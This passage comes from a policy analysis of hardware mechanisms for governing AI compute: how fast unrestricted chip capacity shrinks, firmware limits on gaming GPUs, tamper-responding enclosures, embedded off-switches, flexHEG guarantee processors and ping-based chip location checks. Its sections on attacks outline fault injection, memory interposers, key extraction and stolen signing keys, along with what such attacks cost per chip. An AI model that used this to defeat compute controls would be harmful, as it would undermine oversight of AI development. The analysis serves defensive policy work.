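If owners won't update their old chips, a regulator can restrict the new ones and wait. The wait may be fairly short, because the total is growing so fast. If total capacity grows by a factor of g each year, and every new chip is restricted while no old one is, then the unrestricted share after n years is:

1/gⁿ

Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives the latest figure for g, a finding dated November 18, 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, the unrestricted share would fall to 38 percent after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

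Other estimates give similar results. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Its earlier estimate of 3.3-fold a year covered the period since 2022, so it included the faster growth of 2023. Both figures describe sales, while the formula uses the growth of total capacity. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, however, total capacity eventually grows at that rate too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), total capacity tripled in 2025. At that pace, the shares would be 33, 11 and 4 percent.

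The assumption that every new chip is restricted matters more than the exact growth rate. Epoch AI attributes a little over 60 percent of total capacity to Nvidia's chips, and much of the rest to Google and Amazon, which design their own. For growth of 2.6 times a year, the table shows what happens if only 60 percent of new capacity is restricted, and what happens if the hyperscalers, which own 71 percent of the old capacity, agree to update their chips.

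| Unrestricted share of capacity | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new chips restricted, no old chips updated | 100% | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| All new chips restricted, 71% of old capacity updated | 29% | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| 60% of new capacity restricted, no old chips updated | 100% | 63% | 49% | 43% |
| Chips of an owner who refuses to update and gets no new ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

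A restriction that covered only Nvidia's new chips would thus leave more than 40 percent of capacity unrestricted after three years, and that share would never fall below 40 percent. But much of the unrestricted capacity would be in Google's and Amazon's own data centers, where a government could restrict its use through those companies.

The percentages fall because the total grows, while the old chips keep working. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. If that total kept growing 2.6 times a year, it would reach 52 million by the end of 2026. Restricting every chip sold from January 2027 would then leave the equivalent of 52 million H100s unrestricted, compared with 20 million if the restrictions had started a year earlier.

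Some of these chips would wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, but notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Firmware flaws would add to the number of chips that need updating. If restricted chips shipped for three months in 2027 before anyone noticed a serious flaw, about 14 million H100-equivalents would have it, assuming the same rate of growth.

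A dangerous training run needs only a tiny part of this. About 8,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year, the amount that once triggered US reporting rules. That is one in every 6,500 of the 52 million. The unrestricted share is therefore a poor guide to whether someone could still train a large model on unrestricted chips, though it's a better guide to how hard it would be for an ordinary company to find such chips for sale.

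The average doesn't apply to an owner who refuses the update, as the last row of the table shows. By Epoch AI's count, about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that China makes itself. That would be around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. Some of those chips arrived illegally, and their holders would be the least likely to install anything from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 120,000 chips.

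China would also keep getting new chips without the restriction, because its own manufacturers would have no reason to add it. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that China's Huawei shipped 150,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in the last quarter of 2025, with the computing power of about 115,000 H100s. That is a small fraction of world sales, but in theory those chips could complete fourteen runs a year of 10²⁶ operations each.

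An owner who gets no new chips falls behind the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, although data since early 2025 is limited. At the lower rate, the largest training run three years from now would use 64 times as much computing as today's, and a cluster that can barely manage today's could not match it. Waiting for old chips to become obsolete is therefore reasonable if a regulator mainly worries about whoever has the most advanced model. It's a bad plan if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, because the old chips will still be able to train models to that level, and better training methods will let them do it with less computing.

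### Consumer GPUs

These totals cover specialized AI chips but not the gaming cards in home computers. *Compute Governance*, an essay on commodity hardware, observes that proposals in this field consistently assume that advanced AI research needs leading-edge specialized chips. If that assumption is wrong, restricting data-center chips would leave a large supply of hardware unrestricted.

In another online discussion, about how a government might stop AI development by force, a commenter asked whether software could cripple the gaming cards and former cryptocurrency rigs that people could repurpose for training. The commenter reasoned that if Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD all agreed, they could push modified firmware to almost every GPU in an internet-connected Windows computer. This might prevent most existing GPUs from being used for training, at least for a while.

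Companies could plausibly distribute a limit through drivers, since Windows can already install new graphics drivers automatically. Updating firmware would be harder because it is stored on the card and most people never update it. A limit in the driver would have the same weaknesses as Nvidia's mining limiter, and the companies would be imposing it on cards people already own. It would also have to distinguish AI training from gaming. That is easier than distinguishing training from inference, but many games now use the same circuits as AI training to sharpen their images with AI.

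The larger problem is that the patch would mostly reach people with one or two cards, who could not train a model with 10²⁶ operations anyway. If a gaming card can do a tenth of an H100's work, training such a model in a year would take 80,000 cards, and the slow connections between them would raise that number. Only a large organization could assemble so many, and it could easily avoid the patch by running them on Linux with no outside connection.

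CNAS would put its mechanisms mainly on data-center chips. It says limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs may be useful if the government puts export controls on those cards, and notes that in October 2023 the Commerce Department began requiring exporters to notify it about some consumer chips useful for AI. It would prefer that manufacturers make their gaming and data-center designs more distinct, so that gaming cards don't need the mechanisms.

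Gaming cards matter more for running models than for training them. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures of performance. If a patch blocked only training, anyone could still download and run such a model. To prevent that, the companies would also have to block inference on millions of privately owned computers, and anyone who had turned off automatic updates would still have a card that could train and run models.

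## Owners who attack the chip, and hardware designed to resist them

An owner can avoid a restriction by refusing an update only if the chip was sold without that restriction. If a chip needs a license from its first day, an owner who wants to run it without one has to attack the chip itself.

### What physical possession changes

A hacker who breaks into a data center over the internet has to finish before anyone notices, and he can't open the machines or risk breaking them. An owner attacking his own chips has unlimited time and can buy spares to destroy while learning how they work. Nobody will raise the alarm, because the only people who see the attack work for him.

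Ansari, citing RAND, reports that the H100's security features were meant for clouds where customers share machines, and that they "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

The necessary tools are also becoming easier to get. O'Gara and colleagues note that prices are falling for electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and for focused ion beams, which can alter them. Chipmakers use similar equipment to investigate manufacturing faults, so a government could hardly ban it. But circuits are shrinking and chips are gaining layers of wiring, which makes a particular security feature harder to find and reach.

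### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | Assumption it breaks | Can the attacker reuse the work on other chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a fault at start-up | The chip carries out its signature check correctly | The method, but each chip needs its own attack, perhaps at every start |
| Reading or altering external memory | Data outside the processor stays secret and unchanged | The method, but each machine needs its own equipment |
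| Extracting a key from a chip | The chip's private key never leaves it | The method; the key itself only if several chips share it |
| Stealing a signing key | Only the manufacturer or regulator can sign files | Yes, on every chip that trusts the key |

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a disturbance in the power supply during start-up can make an unprotected device accept firmware that the manufacturer never signed. A common defense is to repeat the signature check and compare the results.

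In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from *trusted execution environments* using a device attached to a server's memory. These environments are protected areas of a processor that should keep data private even from the machine's operator. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the way these processors encrypt memory and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. It also says that closely guarded data centers are safer, because the attacker has to install the device on the machine. This security reassures a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the data center's owner.

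Both attacks targeted servers' main processors. An AI chip has its own memory inside its package, where such a device would be much harder to attach. But Nvidia's system for keeping work on its GPUs confidential also relies on a trusted execution environment in the host computer's processor, so a weakness there could affect the GPU's guarantees.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation reports. An owner who extracted a similar secret from a chip could send a regulator a valid report that the chip runs the latest firmware when it doesn't. The owner still couldn't produce operating licenses under Petrie's design, because the chip has only the regulator's public key.

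Stealing a signing key would require no work on the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats this as a serious risk but cites no real case. Hackers allegedly stole a terabyte of data from Nvidia in 2022, which makes it at least plausible that an outsider could reach a chipmaker's secrets.

Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the most serious threat from states. A state that planted a flaw during design or manufacturing could weaken a whole production run without opening any chips.

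### What an attack costs per chip

A simple formula makes Rohlf's point about attack costs and the number of chips more precise:

Cost per working chip = (F/N + c + V)/p

Here F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips the owner tries it on, c is the labor cost per chip, V is the price of a chip, and p is the share of attempts that succeed. Dividing by p accounts for the chips that the owner buys and then ruins.

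Suppose, for illustration, that F is $10 million, c is $2,000, V is $30,000 and p is 0.9. These numbers don't describe any real attack.

- For 10,000 chips, the cost is (1,000 + 2,000 + 30,000)/0.9, or about $36,700 per working chip.
- For 100 chips, it is (100,000 + 2,000 + 30,000)/0.9, or about $147,000.

The small buyer would pay almost five times the price of a chip and would probably give up, but the large buyer would pay only 22 percent more than the price, which would hardly deter it.

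Making the attack harder to develop has little effect on the large buyer. Doubling the development cost, F, to $20 million raises the total to only $37,800 per chip. Raising the labor cost to $20,000 per chip brings the total to $56,700, and reducing the success rate to 50 percent brings it to $66,000.

The formula assumes that a failed attempt ruins the chip. If the chip survives and the owner can try again, each failure adds only labor costs, and the total becomes F/N + c/p + V. With a success rate of 50 percent, that total is $35,000, compared with $66,000 if failures ruin the chip. This difference is a large part of the argument for chips that disable themselves when somebody tampers with them.

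O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying chip designs so that an attack on one doesn't work on the others. If the 10,000 chips came in ten designs, each as hard to break as the original, the owner would have to spend $10 million ten times, raising the cost to about $46,700 per chip. They also point out that AI chips have a working life of around three years, so if each new generation fixes the flaws of the last, attackers have to keep starting again.

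*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If that budget must also cover the chips, and the other numbers stay the same, the project fails only if fewer than about a third of its attempts succeed. If 90 percent of attempts succeeded, labor would have to cost about $59,000 per chip for the project to fail.

The same reasoning supports Ansari's view of what each kind of attacker can do. Companies trying to avoid license fees will mostly look for mistakes in the firmware or the license check, because such an attack costs almost nothing to repeat. Well-funded private groups can buy equipment for inducing faults or for inferring a key from a chip's power use. States can edit individual circuits, but Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for them.

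### Enclosures

The simplest physical defense is a tamper-evident case. Petrie and Aarne would adapt the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials. They acknowledge that some seals from the Cold War can apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data center's chips without being detected.

Random sampling helps the inspector. If an owner has opened 500 of its 10,000 cases, an inspector who examines 100 cases at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one opened case. Even if the owner resealed half of the opened cases perfectly, the chance would still be 92 percent.

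If no inspector will come, the enclosure has to respond to tampering by itself. One design has a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Drilling through a wall changes the mesh's electrical properties, and a monitoring circuit detects this and triggers a response. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage changes or unusual temperatures. An experimental version sends radio waves around the inside of the case and measures their reflections, which a tool pushed through the wall would alter. A battery keeps the sensors working when the owner cuts the power.

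Another design uses the enclosure as a key. No two meshes are exactly alike, so the chip can measure its mesh and compute a secret number from the result, a technique called a *physically unclonable function*. If the chip needs that number to decrypt its firmware, damaging the mesh makes the firmware unreadable, even without a battery. But the measurement can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The firmware may also be the same on every chip, in which case one copy leaked by an employee would be enough to restore all the disabled chips.

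Companies already sell enclosures that respond to tampering, mainly to protect cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products, made by IBM and Private Machines, that have the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such devices. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device was broken.

Estimates of how well these enclosures would resist a state have become less optimistic. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues wrote in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that it was unclear whether a state could defeat the best ones. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought a state probably could, but found the cost per device difficult to estimate. Without an estimate of that cost, which is c in the formula above, nobody outside government can say whether such an attack would be practical on 10,000 chips.

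Heat is the main obstacle to putting an AI chip in one of these enclosures. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, far more than a device that only handles keys. If the wall of the enclosure sits between the chip and its cooling system, all of that heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across the wall is:

ΔT = P × L/(k × A)

P is the heat in watts, L is the wall's thickness, k is how well the material conducts heat, and A is the area of the chip. For a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimeters and a copper wall 2 centimeters thick, Petrie and colleagues calculate a temperature difference of 42°C. That is tolerable, but copper is one of the best conductors, and the wall also has to contain sensors. The enclosure could instead contain its own coolant loop, which would pass the heat to a second loop at the wall. In an air-cooled design, air could flow through a metal foam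 that leaves no straight path for a tool.

A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. It could cover a whole rack, such as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 GPUs. But hardware fails, and every repair requires opening the enclosure. At the failure rate Meta reported when training Llama 3.1, a rack of 72 GPUs would have a failure about once a month. The manufacturer could include spare chips to take over from broken ones. However, an attacker who got through the enclosure would have access to all 72 GPUs, so the attack would take less labor per chip.

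### When to trigger the response

If the enclosure protects secrets, such as the chip's private key, erasing them is a sufficient response to tampering. If it has to stop the owner from ever using the chip without restrictions, it must disable the chip before the attacker can disconnect the mechanism that does this.

Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it. The chip could also contain thousands of *antifuses*, connections that a high voltage makes permanent, placed so that setting them stops the chip's circuits from working. A more experimental option is a thin layer of reactive material that burns the chip's surface. Antifuses have to be part of the original chip design, while capacitors could be added to existing designs.

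All of these destroy expensive hardware, so a false alarm is costly. A mesh can break because somebody drilled through it or a solder joint cracked, and the sensor may give the same reading for both. If each chip had one false alarm per thousand years of use, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 100 a year, or two a week. At $30,000 per chip, that would destroy $3 million worth of chips a year, and the interruptions to training could cost even more.

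Making the sensors less sensitive reduces false alarms but makes tampering harder to detect. Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one. But each extra sensor is another possible source of false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most false alarms from random faults, but not those with a common cause, such as a failed cooling pump that heats every sensor in the case at once.

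A loss of power is even harder to interpret. If a low battery triggers the response, a chip left too long in storage will destroy itself, but otherwise an attacker can wait for the battery to die. O'Gara and colleagues suggest supplying power continuously, even during shipping.

A milder response would be to erase a key that the GPU needs to start. After a false alarm, the owner could send the chip to the manufacturer, which would inspect it and install a new key. The owner would lose the use of the chip for a few weeks rather than permanently. But an attacker who obtained the key some other way could restart the chip, so a failed attempt would no longer guarantee the loss of a chip.

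Self-destruction also creates a sabotage risk, since a hacker who could trigger it remotely could ruin an entire data center. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes keeping the detection and response circuits completely separate from the processor that communicates with the outside.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

An enclosure gives an attacker only one barrier to get through. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the protection throughout the chip instead, in thousands of small *security blocks*. Each block would check its own license and control some circuitry that the chip can't work without.

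Each block has four main parts:

- a random number generator, which produces the challenge that a new license must match and needs only about 70 transistors;
- a circuit of about 9,000 logic gates that checks the license's signature, with the authority's public key wired in permanently;
- a counter that holds the remaining allowance;
- a piece of essential circuitry, such as a switch that directs data left or right depending on its address.

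When the counter reaches zero, the switch stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. Restoring a few switches doesn't help, because the others still spoil the results.

The paper estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, assuming four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would then use up to 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. The paper gives no figure for power. The signature circuits would be active only when a license arrived, so they might use little energy on average, but that would need to be measured. The paper presents a design and reports no simulation or prototype.

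The large number of blocks is meant to make a physical attack unreliable. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip. The chance of disabling 1,000 blocks without damage is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. With 10,000 blocks, it falls to less than 1 in 20,000. Placing the security circuits right next to essential ones makes each attempt riskier, because a slip would break something the attacker needs. According to the paper, the circuits on advanced chips are also too small for the most common ion-beam tools to edit precisely.

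This calculation assumes that each block fails independently. But the blocks are copies of one design, so a mistake in that design could let an attacker bypass all of them. A stolen signing key would also unlock every block that accepts its signatures. And if some part of the chip could do useful work without passing data through any block, the attacker could write software that used only that part. Auditors would have to check the chip's layout for such parts.

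To guard against shared mistakes, the paper proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. One of these blocks would contain 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. For each license, the block selects 50 of them at random, and the license must supply their values. After 100 licenses, an owner who had saved every answer would know at most half of the secret. To forge the next license, the owner would have to guess about 25 unknown bits, which have 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible combinations. Trying them all at one attempt per second would take about a year. However, somebody with the right equipment might read the secret stored in such a block, whereas the main design stores none.

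Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to detect induced faults and to avoid revealing keys through their power use, and he thinks the proposal leaves too little room for it. This is a reasonable objection to the published block, but probably not to the general idea. If each block needed three times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would still use only 1.5 percent of an H100's transistors.

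Managing the licenses could be more of a problem. Each block needs its own license, so a cluster of 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 100 million signatures at every renewal, which would take over half an hour at 50,000 signatures a second. The blocks would also have to send out their challenges. The paper estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, which would cover several hundred blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the challenges would total 160 kilobytes per chip and 1.6 gigabytes for the cluster. Somebody could hide stolen information in that much random-looking data, so a secret facility would have one more reason not to let challenges out.

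Honest owners would face some risk too, because a design flaw in the blocks could stop chips with valid licenses. Fitting thousands of blocks around the other circuits would also complicate the chip's layout.

### A separate guarantee processor

Off-switches like these allow or stop computing regardless of what the chip is being used for. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, would let a chip enforce more detailed rules and prove facts about its work. David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, developed the original concept, and the agency commissioned the reports published in 2025.

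A flexHEG adds a small *guarantee processor* to the AI chip and puts both in a secure enclosure, along with the chip's memory. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the chip has to pass through the guarantee processor, an arrangement that Petrie and Aarne call an *interlock*. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations. The system could enforce it as follows:

1. The guarantee processors establish which chips will take part, and encrypt the data between them so that no other chip can read it.
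2. Each one counts the operations its chip performs and attaches a signed receipt to the results.
3. The guarantee processor on the receiving chip checks the receipt and adds its own chip's operations, without counting the same work twice.
4. If combining two results would take the total over 10²⁶, the guarantee processor blocks the step.
5. When training ends, the developer gets a signed statement that the model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The statement doesn't reveal the exact number or how the model works.

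The guarantee processor also needs a way to confirm that the chip did the work it reported. Petrie and Aarne propose that it repeat a random sample of the calculations. They would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would require about 0.5 percent of that chip's computing power.

Encryption would take more computing power. An H100's fast links carry 900 GB/s, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating each byte takes about 75 operations. That is 6.75 × 10¹³ operations per second, or about 3 percent of the chip's capacity for 8-bit integer operations. Encrypting everything the chip exchanges with its memory would take about 11 percent, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure. Dedicated circuits could reduce both figures.

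The owner needs to trust the guarantee processor too, since it can read everything the chip does. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design so that anyone could check it for hidden surveillance functions and compare it with randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use three processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree.

Petrie and Aarne would ideally build the guarantee processor into the AI chip, where its signals would be hardest for an attacker to interfere with. To avoid waiting for a new chip, they suggest building it into the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Data-center operators can already replace this card with another company's, as Amazon is doing in its NVL72 systems. But the card handles only traffic to the wider network, and the GPUs in a rack exchange much of their data over separate, faster links. To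 learn about that data, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings.

Ansari points out that one processor in a hardened case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but is also a single point of failure. He adds that nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through the guarantee processor. A thief could also steal AI chips before the factory added the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues suggest pairing each chip cryptographically with its own guarantee processor, so that the chip wouldn't work without it, but this requires changing the chip.

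The enclosure is probably the weakest part of a flexHEG. A flexHEG can enforce much more complicated rules than an off-switch can, but an attacker who opens the enclosure without triggering the tamper response can bypass them all. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, and accept that early ones may have to compromise on security. They also want flexHEGs to resist tampering by states, which no enclosure has publicly been shown to do.

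### How soon new chips could have these defenses

| Defense | State of development | Estimated time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Seals and cameras exist; somebody has to adapt them to AI chips | 1 to 3 years |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | On sale for cryptographic devices that produce little heat | 2 to 4 years, as a design goal |
| Embedded off-switches | Design on paper | Probably 1 to 4 years |
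| FlexHEG in a network card or firmware | Basic prototype | 2 to 4 years, if it is easy to integrate |
| FlexHEG built into the chip | Design on paper | 1 to 4 years |

Most of these estimates come from Petrie and Aarne, and the design goal for tamper-responding enclosures comes from the 2024 report. The figure for off-switches is based on the assumption that adding them would take about as long as building a flexHEG into a chip, since both require a new chip design.

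The flexHEG prototype is far from a secure product. In 2024 a team was building it from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. The team did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside group would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working system for leading AI chips. Their estimates for the system's parts add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts.

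Changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make the previous one obsolete for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones at the frontier between late 2030 and the end of 2034.

Petrie and Aarne hoped flexHEGs would be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centers that companies plan to build before 2030. That now looks unlikely, since Ansari still rated both flexHEGs and embedded off-switches as "requires R&D" in April 2026. Governments can require the new hardware through the few companies that dominate advanced chip manufacturing, but Ansari warns that this dominance could be over by the time these defenses are developed and deployed.

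## Checking remotely where a chip is and what it is

The mechanism closest to adoption checks a chip's identity and location but doesn't restrict what the chip can do. A server sends the chip a request to prove its identity and uses the response time to calculate the maximum distance between them. A chip found in the wrong country keeps working, so a government has to respond by sending inspectors, prosecuting or barring the owner from buying more chips.

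US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes the criminal complaint from March, which alleges that an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks. A replica may pass a visual inspection, but it can't sign a message with a key that exists only inside a genuine chip.

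### Timing a signed answer

A delay-based check, also called ping-based location verification, has four steps.

1. A *landmark*, meaning a server in a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
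4. It converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be random so that the owner can't predict it, have the chip sign it in advance, and leave the answer on a computer near the landmark.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. These delays widen the circle in which the chip could be, but they can't place an untampered chip outside it.

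An owner can add delay by holding back the answer, but can't remove the time the signal spends traveling. Suppose a company claims that its chips are in Kuala Lumpur when they are in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would answer a landmark there within a few milliseconds, but the round trip to Shenzhen takes at least 25 milliseconds, even through a straight cable. A relay computer in Kuala Lumpur doesn't help, because the random number still has to reach the chip in Shenzhen and the signature still has to come back.

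The 200 km figure applies to ordinary fiber, and radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A regulator worried about a private radio link would have to widen the 10-millisecond circle to a radius of 1,500 km. The round trip to Shenzhen would take about 17 milliseconds even by radio, so the company in the example would still fail the check.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raises a more practical concern about *dark fiber*, which is cable that an owner can lease for private use. Signals on it avoid most of the congestion and detours of the public internet. They still can't exceed 200 km per millisecond, but they can mislead a regulator who assumes ordinary internet speeds to narrow down a chip's location. If normal traffic covered only 100 km per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip would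 seem to put the chip within 500 km. A chip on a direct private cable could be almost twice as far away.

IAPS distinguishes between finding a chip that could be anywhere and confirming that it is outside a restricted country. Finding a chip requires comparing the delays measured from several landmarks, and an owner can distort the estimate by delaying some answers more than others. One sufficiently fast answer can confirm that the chip is outside a restricted country. IAPS thinks this narrower check is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the general problem still needs research.

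Delay-based checks are imprecise, with an error of roughly 10 to 1,000 km by IAPS's estimate. GPS can usually locate a device to within 3 to 100 meters, but its signals may not reach inside a data center and can be faked with about $200 of equipment. Delay-based checks are more useful for an export rule that only concerns countries, because they are harder to fake and the rule doesn't require a precise location.

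### How many landmarks the system needs

If the landmarks are too far apart, even an honest owner can't prove much about where a chip is. Suppose the nearest landmark to a chip in Kuala Lumpur is in Tokyo, 5,300 km away. The answer takes at least 53 milliseconds and in practice perhaps 70, which shows only that the chip is within 7,000 km of Tokyo, an area that includes all of China. A landmark in Singapore, about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur, might get an answer in 6 milliseconds, which would place the chip within 600 km of Singapore and therefore outside China.

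Chips near a border are harder to check. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive the chip's answer within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. If the chip took a full millisecond to sign, only 0.4 milliseconds would remain for the network. Whoever runs the check could subtract the signing time only if they were certain that nobody could produce the same signature faster. Visiting a data center in Hanoi might be simpler than checking it remotely.

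IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It probably needs no new hardware on the chip, but somebody has to secure the landmarks, because a compromised landmark could report a false time.

### Copied keys and silent chips

If the owner extracts a chip's private key, a computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the random numbers while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The landmark then receives a fast answer with a valid signature and records the chip as present. This false answer would be worse for a regulator than no answer, because it would not prompt an investigation. Each chip should have its own key, though, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys.

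In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. That would improve on the puzzles of Monfared and colleagues, which could identify a GPU's model but not the individual chip. But the method might confuse some GPUs if it had to distinguish millions, and the fingerprint would have to stay recognizable as the chip aged.

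A smuggler can avoid the expense of extracting keys by disconnecting the chips. The landmark then gets no response, but this may have an innocent cause, as a missing attestation report may. If 1 percent of a million registered chips did not respond on a typical day, 10,000 would need explaining. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not visit them all. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

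A register that grouped chips by buyer and address would make it easier to tell whether chips that stopped responding had broken or been smuggled. Broken chips would stop responding a few at a time across many sites, whereas the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case would all have stopped at one address.

A slower smuggling operation would be harder to notice. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. That average of about 44 chips a day would be hard to detect among 10,000 that failed to respond for ordinary reasons. The buyer's record would look much more unusual, because it would show a drug company with thousands of chips that rarely or never responded.

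Some proposals would make a chip's operation depend on the result of the location check. IAPS mentions *region locking*, which would disable a chip or reduce its networking speed if nobody could verify its location. A smuggler who disconnected the chip to avoid the check would then lose some or all of its use. But the chip would need the same defenses as one that requires an operating license, and a broken landmark server or a damaged undersea cable could stop an honest owner's work.

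### The CSET assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares methods of tracking chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It concludes that ping-based checks and physical inspections are the most feasible, and that ping-based checks are more robust than inventory software, inspections by mail or video, and other kinds of geolocation.

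CSET recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up on leads. It expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million, but CSET's system would also need inspectors and an organization to run it. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET finds pings more cost-effective than inspections and suggests that a few inspections would be enough to supplement them. Pings also scale better, because adding a chip requires only another exchange of messages, whereas inspectors may have to visit each additional site.

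CSET endorses location checks with reservations. It expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says that their shortcomings limit their net value and have received too little attention. This assessment seems fair. A fast response is good evidence of a chip's location if the chip's key is secure, but a smuggler who expects the check will probably keep the chip from responding, and someone then has to find it by other means.

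CSET also recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is elsewhere, even after several resales. Otherwise each seller could say the chip was now someone else's responsibility. The responsible organization could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET prefers that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chipmaker that ran them might have to report its best customers.

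CSET proposes starting with flexible rules that let companies test different methods. BIS could later require the methods that worked best or leave the choice to companies.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, does part of this remote checking. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool to help data-center operators keep their GPUs running well. The service can't change a GPU's settings or operation, and Nvidia said in the announcement that its GPUs have no kill switches.

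The operator installs an agent, a small open-source program that only reads data, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects power use, temperature, errors, the load on the GPU and its memory, and the health of the links between chips. It also records software and firmware versions, which help operators find servers with inconsistent settings. The agent sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service, where the operator can view it. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 and does not charge for it.

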